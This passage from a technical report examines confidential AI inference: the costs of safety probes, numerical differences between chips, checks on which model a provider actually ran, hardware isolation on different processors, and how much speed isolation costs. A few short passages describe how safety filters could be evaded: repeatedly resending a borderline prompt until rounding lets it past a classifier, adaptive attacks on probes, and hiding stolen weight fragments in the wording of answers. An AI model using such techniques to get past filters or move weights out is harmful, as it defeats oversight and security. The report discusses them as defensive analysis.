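This makes filtering much cheaper for some parties than for others. A developer that runs its own service, as Anthropic does, has the activations and can train the probe. If a cloud company sells the inference, the developer could include a probe in the software it hands over, but the cloud company would run the probe and might not report what it flags. A reseller, or a customer that buys answers through an API, can check only text, so it has to pay for a guard model or send the text to someone else's.

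A company that runs an open model on its own hardware has the activations too, but it may not have the training data. Reflection trained its probe on over a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations. The probe works only with Beam, so a new main model needs a new probe. The probe's rules are also fixed when it is trained. A host that offers a hundred open models would need a hundred probes, so it might reasonably choose one guard model for all of them and accept the higher running cost.

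Probes don't always beat text classifiers on accuracy either. Alfano and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large open model reading the text, caught 72.7%. They caught nearly equal shares of whole harmful sessions, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, and Kimi K3 in 0.03%. The comparison also favours the probe, because Reflection trained it on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions.

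It is less clear how well probes withstand attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. In a replay of old attacks, Reflection's probe would have cut an automated attacker's success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Kramár and colleagues, however, say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A second classifier that reads the text is therefore still worth paying for.

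In a confidential service, the probe can run in the same protected area as the main model, so it doesn't send the conversation anywhere new. But at Anthropic's escalation rate, about one exchange in eighteen also goes to the text classifier, and the operator must either fit that classifier into the same protected area or attest another machine for it.

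## Different processors: matching outputs and uneven support for isolation

A probe works only if the main model produces roughly the same activations once deployed as it did when the developer trained the probe. This is harder to guarantee when a model runs on several kinds of chip, as many of the largest now do. The developer also has to write and test separate software for each kind, and some of the chips may not support hardware isolation.

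### Why developers use several kinds of chip

The main reason is supply. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in spring 2026. To serve that demand, Anthropic ordered several gigawatts of TPU capacity, which it expects to come online from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

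A developer's cloud partners also affect which chips it uses. Anthropic gets Trainium chips from AWS, TPUs from Google and NVIDIA GPUs from Microsoft, according to Converge Digest. In July 2026, AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the companies adopting Helios, its new 72-GPU system, according to DataCentreNews UK.

Some developers want their own chips to cut costs and depend less on NVIDIA. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) gives both reasons for OpenAI's inference chip, which was designed with help from Broadcom. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on three open models, using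 each chip's rated power. It plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026.

OpenAI will use Jalapeño alongside its other chips. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, and OpenAI's vice president of hardware told Axios that the company would also need chips from NVIDIA, AMD and others. Anthropic confirmed the same month that it was looking into a chip of its own.

Each new chip needs new low-level programs, called kernels, for the model's arithmetic. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three open models running fast on the Jalapeño chip within two months. But every port adds code, and a mistake in that code can affect one chip and not the others.

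### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic wanted users to get answers of the same quality from Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping infrastructure faults in August and early September 2025, only two of which were specific to one chip.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context (1 million tokens). A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to those servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

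On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault involved the compiler, the program that translates Claude's software into TPU instructions. To choose the next token, the service ranks the candidates by probability and picks from the top of the list. Claude calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits to save time. Because of this mismatch, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes did not, and the most likely token dropped off the list. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

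In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a worse bug in approximate top-k, a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

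| Fault | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| TPU misconfiguration | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 (no share published) | None | None |
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 (no share published) | None | None |

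The quality of Claude's answers therefore depended on where customers bought access. In the worst hour, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted was about ninety times the peak share on Bedrock.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of servers. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change the final result. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month.

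Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. This problem would be worse in a confidential service where engineers can't read any conversation that a user hasn't shared. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which should work in a confidential service too, since the operator can write the test prompts itself.

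### Why the order of a sum matters

Even chips without faults can disagree, because they round numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent even whole numbers but not odd ones. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between two permitted values, and the usual rounding rule takes it back to 256. The result of adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

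(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation. The chip does many of these additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the kernel. Chips often keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller than in this example. But as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out, higher precision reduces the differences without guaranteeing that they disappear.

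Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, trace differences in output between GPUs to serving software, which chooses different kernels for different GPUs. These kernels add numbers in different orders, so the same prompt can produce different text on two GPUs even if the model always picks the most likely token.

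One chip can also give two answers to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A kernel may give identical results for batches of the same size, but batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. If the size changes, the software may add numbers in a different order, and this alone can give a user different answers to the same question at noon and at midnight.

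Most of these differences are too small to change the next token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the exception, in which two tokens have almost the same probability and a rounding error changes which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can be completely different.

### Classifier scores near the threshold

A safety classifier turns a sum into a score and compares the score with a threshold, so rounding can also change its decision. The logistic function that linear probes use turns a sum of 0 into a score of 0.5. Suppose the filter blocks requests that score 0.5 or higher. If one chip calculates a sum of 0.002 and another calculates −0.002 for the same request, the scores are 0.5005 and 0.4995, so the filter blocks the request on the first chip and allows it on the second.

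This should affect very few requests. Suppose 1% of exchanges score between 0.4 and 0.6, spread evenly over that range, and rounding can move a score by up to 0.001. Only exchanges within 0.001 of the threshold, about one in ten thousand, could get a different decision. The filter's overall error rate would hardly change. But an attacker with a borderline prompt could keep resending it until the rounding in one batch let it through, and an auditor who reran a disputed request might not get the original decision.

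A change that moves all the scores in the same direction is more serious. For example, an operator might store the weights in fewer bits on one platform to save memory. This changes the activations, so a probe trained on the original version might give typical attacks a score of 0.45 instead of 0.55. The operator would have to test the probe on each platform and perhaps set a different threshold for each.

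Published measurements of safety behaviour across chips are hard to find. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give refusal rates or filter errors by platform. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures differences in token probabilities, not only in the finished text. This is closer to what a filter designer needs, because a probability can shift even when the words don't change. But a direct test would run the same harmful prompts and probe on a TPU, a Trainium chip and an NVIDIA GPU, and count how many decisions change.

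### Making the outputs match

Engineers can remove some of the differences by fixing the order of the additions. In Cooper and colleagues' method, the order depends only on the size and shape of the calculation, so every GPU performs the same sequence of operations. The outputs of the model's linear layers, which do its large matrix multiplications, were identical to the last bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for producing identical outputs on different GPUs.

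This result covers only the linear layers on NVIDIA's GPUs. In principle, other chips could produce the same outputs if they followed the same arithmetic standard and performed the operations in the same order. A developer that also serves a model on TPUs and Trainium would still have to show that each of them does.

Most users have little need for identical answers, because chat services usually choose tokens partly at random. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues that variation is valuable and that developers shouldn't try to make inference deterministic. Identical answers are more useful to auditors, because if an honest rerun always gives the same result, any difference is evidence of a fault or of cheating.

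### Checking which model ran

A provider can save money by running something cheaper than the model it sells. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways to do this, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights in fewer bits, shortening the context and reusing an old answer to a similar question. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the text alone. Anthropic says in its postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no direct way to confirm this.

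Customers can run some tests without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, describes a test that compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected the typical kind of alteration about 77% of the time. But normally only the developer has the weights of a closed model, so customers can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. This shows whether something has changed but not which model is running.

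*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the developer's own API as the trusted copy. The customer requests many one-token answers from both the developer and another provider, then compares how often each answer appears. One check takes at most a few hundred tokens. The method suits a customer who buys a model through a reseller, but it can't help one who doubts the developer. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model, so the customer has to keep changing them.

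These tests also work better on some models than on others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how well a simple text classifier distinguished compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3 from the 16-bit original. On the 70-billion-parameter model it was almost perfect, with AUROC scores of 1.00 for a 4-bit version and 0.99 for an 8-bit one. On the 8-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.53 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

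The evidence is much stronger if the provider shares the random seed it used to choose tokens. A checker with the weights can then rerun the request and should get the same tokens, except at a few near-ties where rounding changes the choice. Using this method, *DiFR* (2025) detected 4-bit compression from 300 tokens of output with an AUROC above 0.999. The provider does no extra computing. But for a closed model, the checker must be someone the developer trusts with the weights.

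In another method, TOPLOC, the provider publishes compact fingerprints of the model's activations, and these fingerprints tolerate small rounding differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run it through the model afterwards and publish matching fingerprints. A match therefore does not prove that the model chose the words.

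A thief who controls an inference server could hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, and a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop this unless it was extremely tight. Regenerating some answers with their original random seeds could reveal words that the model's normal sampling doesn't explain.

Cryptographers have also built systems that prove a model ran correctly, and a customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. According to *From Models to Services*, one such system, zkLLM, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes just under 15 minutes per proof. That might be fast enough for an occasional audit but is far too slow for a chat service.

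Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation than repeating all of it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations that enter and leave each block of layers, along with their hashes. The customer picks some blocks and recalculates them inside a TEE. If the provider used a different model, the recalculated values won't match the recorded ones.

Methods that compare calculations across different chips have to allow for differences in rounding. A provider with four kinds of chip needs a margin wide enough for all four, or a separate one for each. A change that stays within the margin will go unnoticed. *FlashProve-Next* makes its margin explicit with public limits on how much of the calculation may fall outside the rounding tolerance and how many tokens may break the sampling rule.

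Attestation avoids the rounding problem because it identifies the software a machine is running instead of checking its output. But it is limited by how well each chip supports it.

### Which chips support isolation

The table summarises what the manufacturers and cloud companies have documented. "Not documented" means their public descriptions of the chip's security or design don't cover the feature, though the chip may still have it.

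| Processor | Protection of accelerator memory | Encryption of links | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Host can't read it in confidential mode | CPU to GPU: yes. GPU to GPU: no in the eight-GPU mode | GPU, plus the switches in the eight-GPU mode |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Host can't read it in confidential mode | CPU to GPU and between up to eight GPUs | GPU |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Covers memory and registers | Across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | GPU and platform |
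| Google TPU, from Trillium on | No administrative access to workloads; encryption of the TPU's own memory not documented | Between servers; direct TPU-to-TPU links not documented | Yes, checked by Google's internal systems |
| AWS Trainium | No operator access; memory encryption documented only for CPUs | Promised for Trainium2 in 2024; no details documented | Software on the virtual machine; not documented for the chip |
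| AMD MI455X | TEE with memory encryption | Optional between GPUs | Device-level |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

NVIDIA has the most detailed documentation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a Hopper GPU can't read the memory of a confidential VM directly. The CPU therefore places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. The CPU must also support confidential VMs, through either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

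Hopper's isolation is weaker when a model is too large for one GPU, because the operator then has to use the mode that combines eight GPUs. To make this mode faster, NVIDIA did not encrypt the traffic between the GPUs. Someone who could tap the connections inside the server might read the intermediate values passing over them.

Blackwell fixes this with dedicated encryption hardware on the links between GPUs. It can also encrypt data directly on the link to the CPU, which removes the need for bounce buffers, but the CPU and any switch in between must support this. Software support can arrive later than the chip. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user with eight GPUs in a confidential VM found that the links between them didn't appear. Someone replied that support for the B200 would come in a later release. NVIDIA now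 lists that support as available.

Rubin, the next generation, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first system of that size to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. This matters for models too large for eight GPUs, because on Blackwell they have to send data outside the protected group.

NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" mode, in which a developer rents a whole server from a cloud company and runs all the software on it, including the host. The trusted area includes the developer's own administrators but not the cloud company. The mode therefore protects the weights from the cloud company, but it doesn't by itself assure users that the developer can't read their prompts.

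Google says its TPU platform has security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), this platform began with Trillium, the sixth generation of TPU. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, only attested software runs on them, and they encrypt their connections to other servers. The post by elsiejang1, however, lists TPUs among chips that don't yet support confidential computing. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Google built its platform for its own service and checks the attestation internally. An outside company that rents TPUs would need evidence it could check itself.

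NCC Group reviewed Google's design over 100 working days. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (*Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025) conclude that it gives users strong protection from malicious insiders, but not from a decision by Google as a whole. A central Google system approves every server and could in principle approve one that copies users' data. The consultants add that whoever designs the chip can always build in a way to extract data. This applies to NVIDIA too, but NVIDIA doesn't usually run the data centre, so a customer's data is safe unless NVIDIA and the data centre's operator cooperate or one of them breaks the other's protection.

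Google Cloud uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Intel's TDX in the part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute that it hosts. An outside company can check the attestation of these chips, though Apple may have had other reasons for choosing them.

For Trainium, AWS relies mainly on its Nitro System. AWS says that its operators have no mechanism for reaching data that customers send to an accelerator, and *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) extends the claim to all AWS "hardware platforms and AI accelerators". But the memory encryption AWS describes is for CPUs. AWS's attestation proves which software started on the virtual machine but doesn't include a signed statement from the Trainium chip. In 2024, AWS said that Trainium2 would support an "end-to-end encrypted flow" but didn't explain which links this would cover (AWSInsider, 2024). These protections may satisfy a developer that trusts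 AWS, but they give much less assurance to one that wants protection from AWS.

AMD's MI455X, the GPU in its Helios racks, looks similar to NVIDIA's recent chips on paper. AMD describes a hardware root of trust and a TEE that includes the connection to the CPU. When a virtual machine uses several GPUs, the protected area extends to all of them. AMD also describes encryption between GPUs, but it is optional, so customers should check that the operator has turned it on.

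OpenAI's August 2026 report on its Jalapeño chip covers speed, power use and programming, but doesn't mention memory encryption, encrypted links or attestation. If Jalapeño has no attestation, OpenAI will have to keep its Private Inference traffic on other chips.

Gaps in support for isolation put weights at more risk than prompts. A prompt goes to one group of servers, so an operator can send confidential requests only to chips with good isolation, but the weights have to be on every chip that serves the model. Anthropic's trusted loader is one way to protect weights on chips without built-in support for isolation, and Anthropic has asked chip designers to add that support. Until they do, a developer can keep its most valuable model on well-protected chips and serve older models on the rest, but this gives up some of the extra supply that led it to use several kinds of chip.

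## What hardware isolation costs in speed and machines

Hardware isolation slows the service even on chips that support it well, so the operator needs more chips to serve the same users. Published measurements of the loss range from about 1% to nearly 40% of normal output. Much of the difference depends on how often the serving software moves data between the CPU and the accelerator.

### Where the time goes

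Isolation barely slows arithmetic inside the accelerator. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that an NVIDIA B300 in confidential mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The GPU protects its memory by blocking outside access, not by encrypting the contents, so it can read the weights and the KV cache almost as usual, though a separate test of memory speed showed a drop of about 9%.

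Data moves much more slowly between the confidential VM and the GPU because the CPU has to encrypt it and pass it through the bounce buffer. In ordinary mode, the GPU can fetch data straight from the program's memory. Yang, Sonji and Jog measured the difference on an H100 in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. Across the programs they tested, copies took 5.8 times as long on average in confidential mode, while the GPU's computing time rose by only 0.48%. Telling the GPU to start a kernel took 1.42 times as long.

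Hardware isolation increases both the fixed time each copy takes and the time per byte. On the B300, large transfers to the GPU slowed from 55 GB a second to 11. A 32-byte transfer from the GPU took 40 microseconds instead of 17, nearly all of it fixed time. Copies also have to wait for one another. When Yin and Wang sent small copies through sixteen parallel queues, they gained almost nothing over a single queue. This is a problem for serving software, which normally saves time by copying out one set of results while it prepares the next.

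### Why large models and long inputs hide the cost

A server works in steps, and each step usually adds one token to every conversation in the batch. If isolation adds a fixed time to each step, the share of output lost is:

loss = added time / (normal time + added time)

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, ran a model with 9 billion parameters in vLLM on a B200 GPU. The CPU sent the GPU about 185 separate commands per step, and each took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds, which reduced the server's output by a third. If the normal step had taken 20 milliseconds, the same delay would have reduced output by about 10%.

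Larger models, bigger batches and longer inputs give the GPU more to compute for each command it receives. A small model that answers one user at a time has the shortest steps, so it usually loses the largest share of its speed to hardware isolation.

Operators can also send the GPU fewer commands. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, Asad and Grunseid found that isolation made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with the whole step in one graph. Real serving software often splits a step into many smaller graphs, so it gets only part of this benefit.

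### Results on Hopper GPUs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result, a loss of speed below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for a model with 70 billion parameters. Three of its five authors worked at Phala, which sells confidential cloud services. The 70-billion-parameter model produced only about 2.5 tokens a second on an H100, with or without isolation, and at 400 milliseconds a token, an extra half millisecond makes no visible difference. A well-tuned service would run the model much faster, so the same delay would probably slow it by a larger proportion.

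*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of 4 to 8% on a rented H100. The researchers work at ETH Zurich, and Intel supplied hardware for the study. Two studies from 2026 found much larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% on a rented Google Cloud machine. Those are percentages of the slower, confidential speed, so the losses were 15.0% and 17.5% of normal output.

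In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested an H200 with a system that checks the individual program in addition to the usual attestation of the VM. The extra check did not measurably slow the system. The confidential VM itself was slower, with a throughput gap that fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as batches grew. The delay between tokens rose by 73.9% and 35.2% respectively, which suggests that the throughput gaps are percentages of the confidential VM's speed. If so, the VM lost about 39% and 26% of normal output. Scontain, one of the companies behind the study, makes the software that performs the extra check.

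| Study | GPU and model | Load | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, Llama-3.1-8B | One request at a time | 8.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
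| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1 to 64, with 128 tokens in and out | About 39%, falling to 26% |

Zhu and colleagues and Schambach and colleagues tested models of the same size but got very different results. Faster software explains only part of the difference. Schambach and colleagues stored the weights in 1 byte each and used NVIDIA's optimised serving program, which shortens the normal time per token and makes any delay a larger share of it. But on the H100, isolation added only about 0.55 milliseconds to the 7.6 that Zhu and colleagues' model normally took per token. Even if better software halved the normal time, the same delay would reduce speed by only 13%. The faster program may also have exchanged data with the GPU more often, and Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production server. An operator can't assume that a figure from one of these studies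 will apply to a different set-up.

### Getting the speed back on Blackwell

The newer Blackwell GPUs compute faster, so the same delay takes up a larger share of each step. Yin and Wang, who also work at Phala, measured these speeds on a single B300:

| Model | Ordinary tokens per second | Isolated tokens per second | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, at about 1.2 requests a second | 1,193 | 1,180 | 1.1% |
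| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B lost little because requests arrived slowly and the link to the GPU was idle most of the time. Yin and Wang put the loss for busy servers at 13 to 27%. The two models that lost most are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This makes the arithmetic quick, but choosing the parameters involves more small transfers.

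Yin and Wang traced most of the slowdown in Qwen3.6-27B to one kind of small copy, which vLLM made six times per step. Each took 1.4 milliseconds in confidential mode instead of 0.03. Combining some of the copies or reusing the same memory barely helped. The problem was vLLM's default schedule, which copies out the results of one step while preparing the next. This overlap normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but in confidential mode it adds about 4, because the copies have to queue.

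A single setting turns the overlap off. This raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 for an ordinary server, recovering 57% of the loss. An ordinary server with the overlap off produced 4,153, so isolation itself then reduced output by only about 1%. But in another set of runs with the same number of simultaneous requests (128), the setting recovered only about 22% of the loss, and with 512 requests it recovered nothing.

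Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that lets a separate CPU thread wait for the copies while the main program carries on. With 512 requests, output rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, against 6,020 on an ordinary server. The patched server therefore reached 92% of normal speed and closed about half of the gap, although Yin and Wang describe the patch as closing up to 92% of it. They ran each B300 test only once and had to return the machine before they could repeat this one. The same approach gave a 6 to 7% gain on an H200.

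Asad and Grunseid got better results from a similar patch for SGLang, another serving program. Without it, Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% of its output on one B200. With the patch and full use of CUDA graphs, a compressed 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in most tests, though it lost 6.5% with one combination of long prompts and long answers. Part of this difference comes from model size, because a larger model hides more of the delay. But in another single-GPU test, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, which matched the ordinary server. Most of the loss on one GPU therefore seems to come from software that operators can fix.

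NVIDIA used similar changes in its own tests. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its table for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, and only two of the fourteen settings reached 98%. The average loss was 4.9% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192. These results are good enough for most services, but they are probably close to the best an operator can expect from that model and software, because NVIDIA sells the chips and chose the set-up.

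### When a model needs several GPUs

Splitting a model over several Blackwell GPUs means encrypting the traffic between them, which slowed these links by 10 to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The effect on output depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its output on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four when it wrote answers of 2,048 tokens. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the output of eight, so four are the better choice for a model like this.

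The slowdown is larger when answers are short. The same model on eight GPUs lost 14% of its speed when its answers were only 256 tokens long. Processing the prompt requires heavy traffic between the GPUs, and this step makes up a larger share of the work when the answer is short.

When a model runs on several GPUs, hardware isolation can slow it more with longer inputs. When Asad and Grunseid split a model's attention calculations (which relate each token to earlier ones) between pairs of GPUs, the loss of speed grew from 9% with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. They also tested a different model without splitting these calculations, and its loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

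Models spread over several servers may be even harder to run in confidential mode. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a network card and GPU memory, so data must pass through the CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a drop from 40 to 3 GB a second for confidential H100s. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how this slower transfer affects a service, so their low figures don't establish the overhead for the very largest models.

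### Moving caches and models

A server can save GPU memory by moving the KV cache of an idle conversation to the CPU's memory and restoring it when the user returns. The transfer is slow even without isolation. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives 15 milliseconds to transfer a 50 GB cache from GPU memory and 800 milliseconds from CPU memory. The transfer from CPU memory would take about 4.5 seconds at the 11 GB a second that Yin and Wang measured in confidential mode.

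In their own test, Yin and Wang restored a cache of about 1.1 GB for each request to a small model. Isolation increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlap brought the wait back down to 413 milliseconds, because the cache no longer competed with the small copies. On another Blackwell GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, they also set the server to save only the parts of the cache it had used at least twice. This cut the wait in confidential mode from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

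Loading a model moves even more data. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto an isolated B300 with the default software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight encrypted connections to the GPU in advance and using them in parallel. The default loader was slow for other reasons too, since running it with eight threads cut the time from 287 seconds to 57.

Slow loading matters most to an operator that keeps swapping models on the same GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues swapped three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without isolation, so isolation reduced it by 31 to 41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the server met the deadline for half of the requests with isolation and 70% without it. Once a model was loaded, it ran equally fast in both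 modes.

Attestation adds very little to these times. It took about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' tests, and a server normally does it once at start-up.

### How many more machines

If an operator's accelerators are already working at full capacity, the number needed with isolation is:

machines with isolation = machines without it / (1 − loss)

An operator that needs 100 accelerators without isolation needs 104 if isolation slows each one by 3%, 115 if it slows them by 13%, and 137 if it slows them by 27%. Adding only 27 accelerators to offset a 27% loss wouldn't be enough, because the new ones are slower too. At 73% of normal speed, 127 accelerators do the work of about 93.

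An operator with spare capacity might not need more machines to run with isolation, but it will have less room for busy periods. In Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the isolated server reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary one could still do a little more. At that load, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with isolation and 2.9 seconds without. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25% extra capacity on similar machines, then testing with real traffic.

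A confidential machine may cost no more to rent than an ordinary one. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*, a page on a price-tracking site, listed Microsoft's confidential VM with one H100 at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region in April 2026. In May, CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* listed the ordinary version at the same price in that region. The confidential VM was more expensive in Central US, at $7.89 an hour.

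The lost speed still costs money because the operator needs more machines to do the same work. At $6.98 an hour, 100 of these machines cost about $6.1 million a year. If they lost 17.5% of their output, as in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the operator would need 122 and pay another $1.3 million a year. Large customers usually negotiate lower prices, but the percentage increase stays the same. These machines are also too small for some models. Microsoft's *nccadsh100v5 series* lists only one size, with a single 94 GB GPU, which can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter.

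### When a CPU is cheaper

A small model can run in a confidential VM without a GPU, which avoids the slow link to the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on recent Intel server processors, which have built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. On a single processor, isolation reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased the delay between tokens by less than 20%. Spreading the work over two processors raised the overhead of Intel's TDX to between 12 and 24%, partly because the processors have to encrypt the data they exchange.

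The CPU was cheaper when few requests arrived at once. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of a million tokens from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using Google Cloud's spot prices, which are discounted rates for machines that Google can take back at short notice. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens, the confidential H100 was up to 100% more expensive for small batches, because most of its computing power went unused. The two cost the same at a batch size of 128. With longer prompts, the CPU lost its advantage at much smaller batch sizes. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned its 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

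These prices date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator should repeat the comparison with current ones. CPU-only inference probably still makes sense for a clinic that sorts a few short messages at a time with a small model, but it is a poor choice for long documents or large models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor. With two processors, it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read.

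## Whether hardware isolation withstands physical and remote attack

Hardware isolation protects only against the kinds of attacker that the chip makers planned for. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks on a TEE not worth the money, even if they remain possible. An attack therefore needs to cost more when the TEE holds something more valuable. A single prompt may be worth a few dollars to a thief, while the weights of a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

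### What the chip makers exclude

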